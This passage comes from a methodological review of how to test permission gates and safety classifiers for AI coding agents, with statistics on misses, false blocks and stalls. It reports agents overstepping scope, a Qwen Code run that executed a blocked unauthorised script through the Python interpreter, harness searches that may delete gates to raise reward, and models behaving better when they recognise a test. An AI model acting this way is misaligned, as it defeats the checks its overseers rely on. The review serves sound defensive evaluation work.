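They also found that stating limits in a request can hide an agent's tendency to overstep. On 76 scenarios, Claude Code running the GLM-4.6 model never overstepped when the request stated what it was allowed to touch, but overstepped in 17.1% of them when that statement was removed. Yang and colleagues saw a similar effect. A test whose prompts spell out every limit is therefore a poor guide to how an agent behaves when users don't. But the effect may be smaller in general. In the full set of 500 scenarios, where the researchers also varied other features, the same agent's rate differed by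 only 2.6 percentage points between requests with and without explicit limits, which could easily be chance.

The choice of harness mattered more. Claude Sonnet 4.6 overstepped in 27.7% of runs in Claude Code, which the researchers tested with its permission gate disabled, and in 1.1% of runs in OpenHands, an open-source harness that tends to ask before continuing. Agents did not seem to leave more tasks unfinished in OpenHands. Averaged over models, they completed about 75% of tasks there and 70% in Claude Code.

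That comparison leaves out some stalls, because Qu and colleagues dropped OpenHands runs that timed out. With two of the models, this removed 12 and 15 of 500 runs, too few to change the result. With a strict gate, dropping stalled runs could reverse the ranking. In the worked example, it would put gate B first because so many of B's runs stalled and would no longer count. Gate B would have finished 890 of 895 tasks safely (99.4%), and gate A 950 of 970 (97.9%).

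The measured rates of overstepping may also be somewhat too high. The researchers used fixed rules to detect overstepping. Two people reviewed a sample of 50 runs and agreed with the rules on 19 of the 25 runs flagged. They found no cases that the rules had missed.

### When a gate costs nothing, and when it costs 76 points

In *NOMOS*, Yu, Kim and Choi (2026) tested one kind of gate on six sets of tasks, and the results differed greatly between sets. Their system uses a language model to turn a written policy into fixed rules, checks those rules for faults such as deadlocks, and applies them to every tool call. Two sets, airline and retail, consist of customer-service requests with a company policy. The other four come from AgentDojo, the benchmark with planted instructions, and the researchers wrote the policies for those. The agent was Google's Gemma 4 26B.

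| Tasks | Completed, no gate | Completed, with gate | Harm, no gate | Harm, with gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 39.2% | 47.6% | 66.3% | 2.6% |
| Retail | 52.4% | 50.2% | 30.8% | 6.9% |
| Travel | 75.0% | 70.0% | 10.0% | 3.6% |
| Banking | 79.2% | 70.8% | 46.5% | 0% |
| Workspace | 87.5% | 65.0% | 7.3% | 0% |
| Slack | 90.5% | 14.3% | 70.5% | 0% |

For the airline and retail tasks, "harm" is the share of the agent's record changes that broke the policy. For the AgentDojo tasks, it is the share of attacks that succeeded, and the completion figures come from separate runs with no attack.

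On the airline tasks, a violation usually ruins the result anyway. If an agent cancels a flight that the customer is not entitled to cancel, the final database is wrong and the benchmark marks the task as failed. Blocking the cancellation gives the agent another chance, so a gate can reduce violations without losing completed tasks. (The increase from 39.2% to 47.6% could be chance, but it was statistically significant when the researchers required success in two, three or four repeated attempts.)

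On the Slack tasks, the gate blocked the agent from sending messages or opening links unless the user had named the channel or address. This stops an attacker who plants an address in a message. It also stops the agent when the user asks for a summary of an article that a colleague posted, because the agent has to take the link from the colleague's message. The rule can't separate the two cases, and task completion fell by 76 points. On banking and travel tasks, users more often name the recipient or hotel themselves, so the same kind of rule reduced completion much less.

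A team would conclude that this gate has no drawbacks if it tested only airline tasks, but that it is unusable if it tested only Slack tasks. For a new deployment, it is useful to know how often legitimate work depends on names and addresses that the agent finds itself.

The banking results also depend on the share of runs under attack. During attacks, the agent completed 67.4% of tasks with the gate and 64.9% without it, because blocked attacks no longer distracted it. Without attacks, the gate lowered the completion rate by 8.3 percentage points. If these differences are real, the gate would increase the total number of completed tasks only if more than about three-quarters of runs were under attack. At realistic attack rates, it would reduce that total, so the reason to use it would be the harm it prevents.

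### Deciding what counts as a violation

A gate can improve safe completion without improving overall completion. On the retail tasks, 52 of the 239 successful runs without a gate contained a violation, compared with 11 of 229 with the gate. Safe completion, the share of all runs that succeeded without a violation, rose from 41.0% to 47.8%, although overall completion fell slightly.

This gain depends on how the tester reads one rule. The retail policy requires the agent to get the customer's confirmation before changing anything. Yu and colleagues counted two changes after a single "yes" as a violation. If one "yes" can cover several changes that the agent has announced, the gain shrinks to 0.7 points, which could be due to chance. The airline gain remained significant under both readings.

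Measuring false blocks also requires an answer key, which can contain the same mistakes as the gate. The researchers compared the gate's refusals on recorded airline runs with handwritten rules, which matched all 228 refusals. But the policy allows basic economy passengers to upgrade to another cabin on the same flights, and both the gate's rules and the handwritten ones forbade this. The researchers found at least four such false refusals only by checking individual cases against the policy.

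Testers also have to count the effects of actions rather than the agent's attempts. When Yu and colleagues repeated the Slack tests with Llama 3.3 70B as the agent, AgentDojo recorded 11 successful attacks out of 105, even though the gate had blocked every harmful call in those 11. AgentDojo scores the attack used in those cases by the calls the agent makes, so it counted the blocked attempts as successes.

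The attack score also missed some real harm. In nine of 560 workspace runs with the same model, AgentDojo recorded a failed attack because the gate stopped the agent from sending data to the attacker. But the attacker had also told the agent to delete the user's emails or files, and the gate allowed some of those deletions. Scoring each run by the final state of the environment would have avoided both errors.

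### Scoring "ask a human" when nobody is there

An automated test has no person to answer a gate's referrals, so the tester must decide what happens after each one. This choice can matter more than the gate's accuracy.

Jia, Liu and colleagues (2026) faced this problem in *FINHARNESS* when they tested LlamaFirewall, an open-source set of guardrails, on an agent that handles financial requests. One part of LlamaFirewall checks whether the agent is still pursuing its proper task. On 107 attacks, this part examined 311 steps. It allowed 153, referred 158 to a person and blocked none. The researchers scored the referrals in two ways.

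| A referral counts as | Legitimate cases approved, of 107 | Successful attacks, of 107 | Approval rate minus attack rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow, with a warning to the agent | 54 (50.5%) | 43 (40.2%) | 10.3 points |
| Block | 28 (26.2%) | 6 (5.6%) | 20.6 points |

With no added defence, the agent approved 41.1% of legitimate cases and 38.3% of attacks succeeded. If a referral counts as "allow", the gate appears to prevent no attacks. If it counts as "block", the gate appears to prevent most attacks but also to block a large share of the legitimate work. Switching from the first way of counting to the second doubles the researchers' summary score, although the gate's decisions are the same.

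How to count a referral to a person depends on what the harness would do in an unattended run. If it would hold or refuse the action until someone answers, the referral counts as a block, and any run that cannot continue without the action counts as a stall. If it would go ahead after a warning, the referral counts as an allow. Leaving referrals out of the count, or treating them as correct because a person could have caught the problem, credits the gate for a review that nobody did.

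The "block" row comes from the recorded "allow" runs. This works only because Jia and colleagues assumed that the first referral would end the case.

If a person will be available to review referrals, the result should fall between the two rows, depending on how well that person judges. In Yan's study, people who had to approve every action stopped about 60% of bad actions and allowed 94% of good ones. A reviewer who performed like them and made one decision per case would let through about 15 of the 37 attacks that depend on the referral and approve about 24 of the 26 legitimate cases. Overall, about 20% of attacks would succeed, and the agent would approve about 49% of legitimate cases. If the reviewer instead stopped only 13.6% of the referred attacks, like Anthropic's testers, about 35% of all attacks would succeed. These figures are only illustrations, because the studies involved different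 kinds of action. The scorecard should also include the number of referrals, since each one takes someone's time.

### Why a denial rate is not an error rate

Developers of a gate in live use can easily count how often it blocks something, but they usually don't know which actions it should have blocked. Anthropic describes the denials in about 10% of Gusto's auto mode sessions as "evidence it's doing real work without slowing legitimate tasks". The figure alone isn't evidence that the gate blocked the right actions or that it didn't slow legitimate tasks.

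If errors are independent, auto mode's published false-block rate of 0.4% gives a session with 26 checked calls about a 10% chance of at least one false block. A company whose sessions averaged around that length could therefore see denials in 10% of them even if no agent proposed anything dangerous. Denials in 10% of sessions could also all be correct blocks that prevented serious harm. The share of sessions with denials also doesn't show whether the agent then found another route, asked the user or stalled.

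A change in the denial rate is just as ambiguous. If it falls from 10% to 5% after an update, the gate may be making fewer false blocks or missing more violations. The agent may also be proposing fewer dangerous actions, or users may have moved their riskiest work to a mode without the gate.

The team could have people review a random sample of denials, with access to the conversation and the relevant policy, to estimate the share that were right. Dividing the estimated number of wrong denials by the number of legitimate actions gives the false-block rate. Following each sampled session to its end would also show how many of the wrong denials led to a stall.

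Misses are violations that the gate allowed, so reviewing denials cannot reveal them. If one allowed action in 5,000 is a violation, a random sample of 1,000 allowed actions would probably contain none. A team can learn more by planting known violations in test runs and counting how many take effect, provided the planted violations resemble the ones real agents propose.

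## Testing a change to the harness

Developers usually keep changing a gate after they build it. *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that five open-source coding harnesses averaged between 1.5 and 18 releases a week. At 18 releases a week, a team has about nine hours to test each one. A release can change the gate or what the agent proposes to it, and developers can learn little about either change from the figures that are easiest to collect.

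### Why progress is the easiest thing to count

Every run of a test task ends in success or failure, so even a small test produces a success rate, but violations are rare and some go unnoticed. Loosening a gate usually raises the success rate because the agent meets fewer obstacles.

Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *HarnessSecurity-Bench*, measured this effect on two coding tasks in environments with planted attack instructions. They ran six harnesses on the same model, once with a second model reviewing the agent's permission requests and once with automatic approval. Removing the reviewer raised the share of task checks that passed from 77.1% to 95.4%, so a team that recorded only task success would have shipped the change. But the change also raised the share of attack checks that succeeded from 29.2% to 95.6%.

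Progress figures from live use have the same gap. Anthropic reports that, among Team and Enterprise customers who adopted auto mode, its users "ship about 25% more PRs". The company describes no method or random assignment, so the most active developers may have been the first to switch. The number of pull requests submitted could also have risen because each one got smaller. Even if auto mode caused the whole increase, the figure would not show how many unauthorised actions came with the extra work. The safety results in the same article come from other tests and sessions.

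Researchers who want to isolate one part of a harness often hold its safety layer fixed. *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (Fan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared 176 settings, varying how the agent planned, which tools it had and how the harness trimmed its history. The study kept the permission layer and the other safety checks on throughout, and measured success and cost. This is a sound way to study planning, but the number of violations can change even when the safety layer stays the same. On 500 GitHub issues, a planning tool raised the success rate of the smallest model, Nemotron-3 30B, from 13.6% to 25.2%, and the model made almost six times as many tool calls. If each call had the same chance of being an unauthorised action that the gate misses, violations per run would also have risen almost sixfold, and the study's results would not show the increase.

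One of the comparisons probably also changed a safety check. The harness's predefined file tools normally stop the agent from editing a file it has not read. In the bash-only setting, Fan and colleagues removed those tools, so the agent had to edit files through the shell. The largest model then solved 69.4% of the issues instead of 65.8%, at less than half the cost. Those figures give a developer a good reason to remove the tools, but they don't measure what the check had been preventing.

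Ben Sghaier and colleagues traced changes in quality to different parts of a harness and found that changes to security components carried little risk. But they measured quality by tasks solved, tokens and tool calls, so a change that let through twice as many violations would have counted as safe if it didn't worsen those measures.

### How many runs a test needs

Suppose a team wants an 80% chance of detecting a real change (80% power) and accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm when nothing has changed (5% significance). If p₁ is the rate with the old harness and p₂ the rate with the new one, the number of runs needed in each arm is roughly

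n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 7.85 comes from the chosen power and significance.

| Change to detect | Needed in each arm |
|---|---|
| Success rises from 60% to 65% | About 1,470 runs |
| Violations double from 0.1% to 0.2% of runs | About 23,500 runs |
| Miss rate on planted dangerous actions falls from 17% to 10% | About 370 cases |

A team that does 1,470 runs per arm will probably detect the gain in success. If the same change doubles the violation rate, the team should expect about 1.5 violations with the old harness and 3 with the new one, and there is about a one in three chance that the new harness will show no more violations than the old one.

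Tests need many more samples as violations become rarer. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates that detecting a fall from 1% to 0.5% takes about 4,670 prompts per arm, and detecting a fall from 0.1% to 0.05% takes about 47,000. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) states the general rule that, for the same relative precision, the number of labelled runs needed grows in inverse proportion to the failure rate.

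Even if a test finds no violations, the true rate may be above zero. If the rate were 3/n, the chance of seeing no violations in n independent runs would be about 5%, so zero violations in n runs gives a 95% upper bound of about 3/n. Zero violations in 1,470 runs is therefore compatible with a rate of 0.2%, the doubled rate in the table. When Yang and colleagues reran their tasks with the user's permissions spelled out, they saw no out-of-scope proposals in 384 runs. For tasks of that kind, the upper bound is about 0.8% for the three products together and 2.3% for any one of them.

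Repeating a scenario provides less evidence than running a new one. Anthropic commissioned a test in which Trajectory Labs, an outside evaluator, tried 72 prompt-injection scenarios ten times each, and none of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode. If the attempts were independent, the upper bound on the attack success rate would be 0.4%. Kaur describes the standard correction for repeated runs, which divides the number of runs by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of runs per scenario and ρ is the correlation between them. With ρ at 0.1, the 720 attempts count as about 380 independent ones, and the bound roughly doubles to 0.8%. If all ten attempts at a scenario always had the same outcome, the 720 would count as only 72, and the bound would be about 4%. Kaur warns that this correction is only approximate.

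The zero is also weak evidence that the gate works. Only 0.09% of attempts on the latest Claude models succeeded even with permission checks bypassed, so almost any gate, including a useless one, would have produced a near-perfect score. Kaur points out that a test is informative only if a bad system would do clearly worse on it than a good one. Testing a gate therefore requires first checking that a good share of the planted attacks succeed when the gate is off.

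Pairing, or running both harnesses on the same tasks, makes a test much more sensitive to changes in the share of tasks solved, because tasks that both solve or both fail drop out of the comparison. If two harnesses disagree on 15% of tasks, the rise from 60% to 65% takes about 470 tasks to detect instead of 1,470 per arm. Pairing let Fan and colleagues call the rise from 65.8% to 69.4% statistically significant with 500 tasks. An unpaired test would need about 2,650 runs per arm to have an 80% chance of detecting that rise. Pairing helps less with violations that happen at random, since two harnesses seldom produce the same one on the same task.

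Small tests can also miss changes in how many tasks an agent completes. Ben Sghaier and colleagues ran 35 successive releases of Qwen Code on 50 tasks with the same model. They found no significant improvement in the share of tasks solved, though later releases used nearly twice as many tokens. With 50 unpaired runs of each version, a success rate of 60% would have to rise to about 84% for a test to have an 80% chance of detecting the change. The study's paired tasks and long series of releases make it more sensitive to a steady trend, but it would not detect a gain or loss of a few percentage points between two neighbouring releases.

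### How far planted cases resemble real ones

Planting dangerous actions could get around the shortage of violations. The table shows that a few hundred of them can reveal a change in the miss rate that would take tens of thousands of ordinary runs to detect by counting violations. *ALE* proposes a similar approach for language models in general, measuring a failure where it is common to estimate its rate where it is rare. Both approaches rely on the rate in one setting predicting the rate in the other.

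That link can be weak. Auto mode's classifier missed 17% of the real overeager actions in Anthropic's tests but only 5.7% of the synthetic leaks, and the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. Attempted theft looks suspicious whatever the user said, but whether an action is overeager depends on what the user meant.

The mix of cases can reverse a result. In this invented example, a new gate is better at stopping leaks but worse at stopping unwanted deletions.

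| | Old gate misses | New gate misses |
|---|---|---|
| Leaks | 6% | 2% |
| Deletions | 17% | 20% |
| Test set with 90% leaks | 7.1% | 3.8% |
| Real use with 90% deletions | 15.9% | 18.2% |

Misses fall by almost half on the test set but rise in real use. A team can guard against this by setting a separate limit for each kind of violation, though it then needs enough cases of each kind.

The wording of test requests matters as much as the choice of dangers. In Yang and colleagues' original runs, the three agents proposed out-of-scope actions for at most 3% of requests that named the target, but for 31% to 75% of requests that gave only a range of tickets and did not say "my". The wording therefore largely determines how many violations there are to measure. The rate of false blocks also depends on the tasks. Claude Code's classifier blocked 37% of authorised actions on those deliberately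 ambiguous tasks and about 12% on tasks with planted instructions, compared with the 0.4% that Anthropic measured on its staff's tool calls. The classifier's version also differed, so these rates don't isolate the effect of the tasks, but none of them can be used as an estimate of the others.

OpenAI also had too few real violations to test the reviewer for Codex. Trębacz and colleagues write that internal traffic "undersamples the long tail" of dangerous situations, so they tested safety on synthetic cases, where the reviewer caught 90.3% of overeager actions. To test usability, they replayed real requests that users had approved, and the reviewer approved 99.1% of them. A reviewer that approved everything would score 100% on this usability test, and users probably approved some requests carelessly that a good reviewer should reject.

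Kaur states the problem formally. A clean result on a test set bounds the violation rate on cases drawn from the same source. It places no bound on the rate in real use without an assumption that connects this source to real use, because all the violations could occur in situations that the test set almost never includes. Cases adapted from real incidents make the assumption easier to defend, but they leave out incidents that nobody noticed.

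### Fixing the limits first

A team that sees the results before setting its acceptance criteria will tend to set criteria that the results meet. *ExecCritic* (2026) sets out a stricter policy for replacing one harness with another. Before either version runs, the person responsible for the release sets the paired tasks, the main measure of quality, the smallest improvement worth having, the tests on which the new version must not do worse, and the cost budget. Nobody may drop or relabel a task afterwards, and the new version replaces the old one only if it meets every condition. The paper reports no trial of this policy, so its effect is unknown.

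For a gate, the conditions should include limits on misses, false blocks and stalls. "No statistically significant rise in violations" is a bad rule because it is easier to pass with a smaller test. A better rule requires the upper end of the confidence interval to be below the limit, so that a team with too little evidence fails. By the 3/n bound, a limit of 0.5% on violating runs then requires at least 600 clean runs.

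Small regressions can also add up across releases. If each release may raise the miss rate by up to half a percentage point over the last one, 20 releases can raise it by 10 points without any of them failing the test. Comparing every candidate with a fixed older version, as well as with the current one, prevents this.

Limits fixed in advance cannot cover a harm that nobody thought of. If a team has limits only for deletions and leaks, a new gate that lets agents spend too much money will pass.

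### Replay and live runs

The natural next step is to replay recorded actions through the old and new gates, which takes few resources and compares both gates on the same actions. The team should run the recordings through the old gate twice to learn how often its decisions change by chance. Yang and colleagues got between 10 and 16 misses from the same checker on the same 24 actions, so a fall from 16 to 10 after a change would be weak evidence of improvement. Replay doesn't show how the agent would respond to a block, and the recordings contain only actions that agents proposed under the old harness.

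Some faults can be found without statistics. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026) recommends tests that check every registered tool, command and setting and fail any that lacks a declared decision. Such a test catches a new file tool whose path parameter has an unfamiliar name, which a gate that checks only for "path" would let through every time. The paper also gives each added safety mechanism its own attack test, because hardening one part can create a vulnerability elsewhere, and includes a set of ordinary tasks in the same review.

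Next, the team runs paired closed-loop tests, repeating the same tasks with each gate switched on. The tasks should include ordinary work, tasks that tempt the agent to overstep and requests it ought to refuse. The team counts the outcomes on the scorecard from the previous section. Only closed-loop runs can show stalls, retries and attacks that succeed by another route. They can also show benefits that replay misses. For example, Yang and colleagues' agents stopped proposing out-of-scope actions once the request stated its limits.

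Closed-loop tests are expensive, so they are usually too small to measure rare violations. Their simulated services may also respond differently from real ones. Kaur adds that an agent may overstep less often in a test than in real use if its model recognises the test.

A change of model calls for the same tests, even if the gate is unchanged. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* notes that parts written to compensate for a weak model, such as forced retries and reminders after an empty reply, can hold back a stronger one. It advises measuring each of these parts on real runs with the new model and removing those that no longer help enough to justify keeping them. It presents this advice as its authors' practice rather than a tested claim.

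### Held-out cases

Developers improve a gate by studying the cases it got wrong. After a few rounds, its score on those cases mostly reflects that tuning rather than how well it would handle new cases. A held-out set contains cases that the developers never see. Kaur recommends that independent bodies keep such sets under controlled access, since public test sets stop being informative once developers train or tune on them.

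A held-out set gradually loses value if a team keeps using it to choose between versions, even if nobody reads the cases. It also leaves out attacks that its writers didn't think of. If the same people wrote the development and held-out sets in the same two weeks, success on the held-out set shows only that a fix works on new examples of familiar attacks.

### Silent running and staged release

A new gate can run beside the old one on live traffic. The old gate makes the decisions, and the harness records what the new one would have decided. This is the first step that uses real requests in their real proportions. Suppose the two gates disagree on 600 of 100,000 calls. If reviewers label those 600 correctly, they know exactly how many more or fewer false blocks and misses the new gate would have made than the old one, without reading the other 99,400.

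Nobody examines the cases where the two gates agree, so violations that both allow go undetected. Silent running also doesn't test how the agent would respond to the new gate's refusals, because the agent never receives them.

The last step is to release the gate to a small share of users and expand if nothing goes wrong. Choosing those users at random would avoid the main weakness of the 25% figure because, apart from chance, the two groups would then differ only in the gate. The team should also record how often each group switches the gate off.

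An early stage is good at catching stalls and floods of false blocks, because users complain about them, but poor at catching misses. Suppose the first group makes 10,000 runs and the new gate doubles the violation rate from 0.1% to 0.2%, causing about 20 violations instead of 10. If people notice one in ten, the team hears of 2 instead of 1. Trębacz and colleagues report that OpenAI monitors Codex's reviewer in production by tracking how often actions need review, approval and rejection rates, added delay, user overrides and the most often flagged commands. These are useful signs of friction, but none counts violations that the reviewer approved. OpenAI looks for those separately, through red-teaming by people and by AI.

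Rolling back restores the old gate but not the deleted files. It also requires the team to suspect the right component. According to Ben Sghaier and colleagues, users who notice that an agent has got worse after an update usually blame the model. Every decline in quality they documented had passed all of the project's automated checks.

### Apollo Research's retest of auto mode

One published test of a change to a gate used a held-out set. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, spent two weeks attacking auto mode's classifier for Anthropic. Apollo's *Red-teaming auto mode* (2026) describes the methods, which included inserting harmful actions into recordings of real coding sessions. Anthropic's account gives the results. Apollo gave Anthropic recommendations and a set of attacks that had succeeded. Anthropic then gave the classifier more facts, such as whether a repository is public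 and whether it contains unsaved work, and added rules about where sensitive data may go.

Apollo retested the classifier on held-out attacks, which Anthropic had never seen. The classifier caught about half of the held-out attacks it had previously missed, and missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. Across the held-out attacks and those shared with Anthropic, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. The held-out result is the better evidence, because Anthropic had studied the shared attacks while making the fix. It suggests that the fix works on new attacks of the kind Apollo writes.

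The benefit also depends on the old miss rate. If that rate is m, the two fractions give a new rate of 0.5m + 0.02(1 − m). A miss rate of 12% becomes about 7.8%, close to the published figure. But below a miss rate of about 4%, the same fix adds more misses than it removes. If the fractions held for real overeager actions, the 17% miss rate would fall to about 10%. A test on only Anthropic's 52 real cases would have less than a one-in-five chance of detecting that fall. Anthropic warns against reading the 7% as the miss rate on real traffic.

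Neither company published a false-block rate for the change, so outsiders can't tell whether the gate improved. A classifier that blocked a random half of everything it used to allow would also catch half of its earlier misses and lose none of its earlier catches, but it would be useless for work because it would block half of the harmless actions it used to allow. Nothing suggests that Anthropic did anything so crude, and extra facts can reduce false blocks. In one of Yang and colleagues' comparisons, adding tool outputs and details of the target cut false blocks from 25% to 16%. But new rules about where code may go could just as easily increase them.

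Apollo also asks whether a gate should step in when the agent makes a risky change or wait until the agent runs or publishes it. Blocking early stops many changes that would never have done harm, but waiting leaves the gate only a few chances to act. A test that counts only misses favours blocking early. Apollo expects to repeat such campaigns when a new version of a monitor ships or when agents start taking more dangerous actions.

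### Switching security mechanisms on and off

HarnessSecurity-Bench is the broadest test of how security settings affect both attacks and the user's tasks. It has 23 coding tasks, and Zhu and colleagues ran each combination of task, harness and setting ten times, for 2,500 runs. After each run, software examined the files, databases and network records, with separate checks for the user's task and the attack. Besides automatic approval, the benchmark covers eight mechanisms that restrict or screen what the agent does.

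| Mechanism | Task checks passed, off | Task checks passed, on | Attack checks succeeded, off | Attack checks succeeded, on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network isolation | 90.9% | 66.4% | 57.1% | 0.8% |
| Read-only mode | 69.8% | 35.8% | 8.3% | 0.8% |
| List of allowed commands | 99.2% | 97.7% | 98.1% | 50.0% |
| List of forbidden commands | 94.6% | 99.8% | 41.7% | 1.3% |
| Limits on external tools | 73.3% | 73.9% | 82.2% | 54.2% |
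| Limits on file paths | 81.6% | 81.9% | 95.0% | 46.9% |
| Distrust of project files | 100% | 80.0% | 75.3% | 40.3% |
| Filter for planted instructions (one harness) | 85.0% | 83.1% | 26.7% | 23.3% |

The rows of this table are not comparable because each mechanism was tested on its own two to four tasks, written to exercise it. The table therefore doesn't show that the list of forbidden commands is the best choice, even though it has the best results. Of the 162 task checks lost under network isolation, 161 required the network, and checks on local code hardly changed. Read-only mode did badly on tasks that required the agent to save changes. As with the Slack tasks in *NOMOS*, how much a mechanism hurts task performance depends on how often legitimate work needs the ability it restricts.

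The gain from the list of forbidden commands also depends on the test set-up. Of the 29 extra task checks that passed, 15 passed because the report no longer contained a signing key that the attack had tricked the agent into copying. Every task in the test contained an attack, so that part of the gain would disappear on ordinary work without attacks.

An average over several harnesses may not describe any of them. Limits on file paths cut successful attacks from 100% to zero in Codex and from 90% to zero in gptme, a small open-source harness. They made no difference in Claude Code and almost none in Qwen Code. The figure for distrusting project files also combines two kinds of result. Gemini CLI did not start in any of its 40 runs, which stopped every attack and every task. The other four harnesses passed as many task checks as before, while successful attacks fell from 75.8% to 50.4%.

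The reviewer from the automatic-approval test also performed unevenly across harnesses, though it was the same model in each. In Codex, 81.7% of attack checks succeeded, compared with 3.3% in Gemini CLI, while about 95% of task checks passed in both. The harness decides which actions need approval, so a change to that routing can make a good reviewer ineffective without altering any of its decisions. Replaying the actions that reached the reviewer would not reveal the problem.

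The effective sample is smaller than 2,500 runs. With the list of allowed commands, each harness's 60 attack checks came from 20 runs of two tasks, so they are far from independent. Successful attack checks fell from 16 to 14 out of 60 with the filter, which could easily be chance. Zhu and colleagues also used only one model, and the effects may differ with another.

A success rate alone can hide an unauthorised action, as it would have in one run with Qwen Code. Poisoned project documents included an instruction that the agent had to run an unauthorised checking script. The list of allowed commands blocked the script. The agent finished the user's task, then ran the script anyway through the Python interpreter, which was on the list. The run passed all six checks for the task and met all three checks for a successful attack. In another run with the same settings, the agent completed the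 task without running the script. Zhu and colleagues advise developers to test every other route to a protected operation, and to repeat those tests whenever tool routing or permissions change.

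## When software rewrites the harness

Developers can have software both write and test edits to a harness. An automated search may try more than a hundred versions of the harness, including its gate, possibly without anyone reading most of them. The more versions it tries, the more likely it is that an unsafe one will pass a safety test by luck, and the search may keep that version if it completes more tasks.

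### The search loop

A search keeps the agent's language model fixed and repeats four steps:

1. The agent runs a batch of tasks with the current harness, which records the traces.
2. A language model called the proposer reads the traces and scores, then edits the harness. It may change prompts, tools, code or the gate.
3. The agent runs tasks with the edited harness, and an evaluator scores the results.
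4. The search adopts the edited version if its scores satisfy an adoption rule. Otherwise it goes back to an earlier version.

Xu (2026), in *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer*, used the same model to do the tasks and to revise the harness. The first harness was 49 lines of Python. After each batch of 60 tasks, the model read the full records and edited the harness. In one run with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the harness grew to 430 lines in five rounds and gained features such as an independent review of finished work. Over three runs, the final harnesses scored an average of 5 points higher than the first one on held-out tasks, about level with Codex. A weaker model, GPT-5.6 Luna, ended with a harness that scored below the original.

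Xu's loop does not use scores to decide whether to adopt a new version. The version only has to pass a few engineering checks, such as a limit on added lines and a trial run with a mock model. A version without its gate could pass all of these checks, and Xu warns that an agent may remove safety restrictions.

Searches can also repair stalls. *Self-Evolving Coding Agents via Harness-Policy Optimization* (2026) describes a search that changed how runs end. The edited harness warns the model when it is about to run out of steps or time and prompts it to submit its best effort. If the submitted patch is empty, the harness prompts the model once to include any newly created files. A search that scores completed tasks can find such repairs because completing a task that would otherwise have stalled raises the score. But correctly blocking an action can lower the score, so the same search could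 also find ways around the gate.

### An adoption rule based on task reward

Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses*, work out when a search should adopt an edit. Each run earns a reward between 0 and 1 for task performance. They call an adoption reliable if it raises the expected reward over the tasks that users bring.

An edit may help with tasks that used to fail and hurt tasks that used to succeed. The overall gain is at least

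L − (1 − Z) × D

Z is the share of runs that currently fail. L is how much the edit adds to the overall average through tasks that currently fail, and D is the average size of the change in reward, up or down, on tasks that currently succeed. Suppose 40% of runs fail and D is at most 5 points. Then an edit raises the average if L is more than 0.6 × 5 = 3 points.

Their Two-Gate rule estimates L and D on a validation set. It accepts an edit only if L is large enough, D is small enough and the guaranteed gain is still positive after allowing for sampling error. Cai and colleagues prove that, under their sampling assumptions, the rule limits the chance of adopting an edit that brings no gain. They also prove that the guaranteed gains add up over successive edits.

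The theorems don't cover harm that the reward leaves out. In the earlier invented example of 1,000 tasks, the agent finished 895 with gate B and committed 5 violations. Without a gate, it finished all 1,000 and committed 100 violations. Suppose a proposer deletes gate B, and the reward is 1 for any finished task. The agent still finishes every task it finished before, so D is zero and L is 10.5 points. With enough validation tasks, the Two-Gate rule accepts the deletion. Reward rises, as the theorem guarantees, but violations increase twentyfold.

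Suppose the reward instead counts only tasks finished safely. Deleting the gate still raises the average, from 89% to 90%. But 80 of the 890 tasks that the agent used to finish safely now end in a violation, so D is about 9 points. A rule that caps D at 5 points would reject the deletion.

Cai and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantees cover expected reward and average performance. The guarantees extend to what users want only if there is a known bound on how far the reward can differ from it. If the reward ignores violations, the difference can be as large as the harm those violations cause.

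An adoption rule can also be too strict. In a trial on data-science problems, Cai and colleagues generated 288 candidate edits. Repeated runs on separate tasks suggested that about a third met the target for improvement, but the validation rule accepted only two. Further runs confirmed that at least one rejected edit was a real improvement, which the validation set had too few tasks to establish. An adoption rule therefore involves the same tradeoff as a gate, and the search stalls if the rule requires more evidence than the tests can provide.

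### Passing a safety test by luck

Suppose a harness commits a violation in 2% of runs. The chance that 50 independent test runs are all clean is 0.98^50, or 36%. If a search produces 20 such harnesses, independent of one another, and tests each on 50 runs, about seven will pass on average. The chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.64^20, or 99.99%. The search will almost certainly find a harness with a clean record, even though all 20 have the same violation rate.

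The problem is worse if unsafe harnesses complete more tasks. Suppose ten candidates have a violation rate of 0.1%, and ten others have a rate of 5% but complete more tasks. Each harness in the second group has an 8% chance of passing a test of 50 runs without a violation, but the chance that at least one of the ten passes is 55%. A search that picks the candidate with the highest task score among those that pass would choose a harness with a 5% violation rate more than half the time.

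Longer tests help, but they take many runs. If 20 harnesses each have a 2% rate, each needs about 297 runs, or 5,940 in total, before the chance that any of them passes falls below 5%. Testing only the winner, on cases the search has never used, takes far fewer. A harness with a 2% rate has less than a 5% chance of passing 149 fresh runs, however many candidates the search tried. But if the search submits another winner after a failed test, each attempt is a new chance to pass by luck.

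Real candidates descend from one another and usually run on the same cases, so they are not independent, which lowers the 99.99% figure. The proposer also reads the results of those cases, so it can fit the harness to them. *Harmony Harness* (2026) reports an extreme case on SecRepoBench, which checks whether code written by an agent works and resists known exploits. On the 30 tasks used in the search, the original harness had a combined score of 46.7%, and one edited harness scored 100% on both checks. None of the security gain carried over to other tasks. In other searches, the proposer had written the types of crash found in the search tasks into the harness. *Harmony Harness* therefore keeps security separate from the reward and measures it on tasks outside the search set.

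### Edits that are safe alone and unsafe together

Testing each edit properly may still not be enough. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Safety Failures in Harness Evolution*, describe a company rule that lets an authorised group use any listed bank account. An edit to the prompt adds Bob to the group, and an edit to the memory adds an account to the list. Each edit is harmless by itself, but together they give Bob access to an account that nobody decided he should have.

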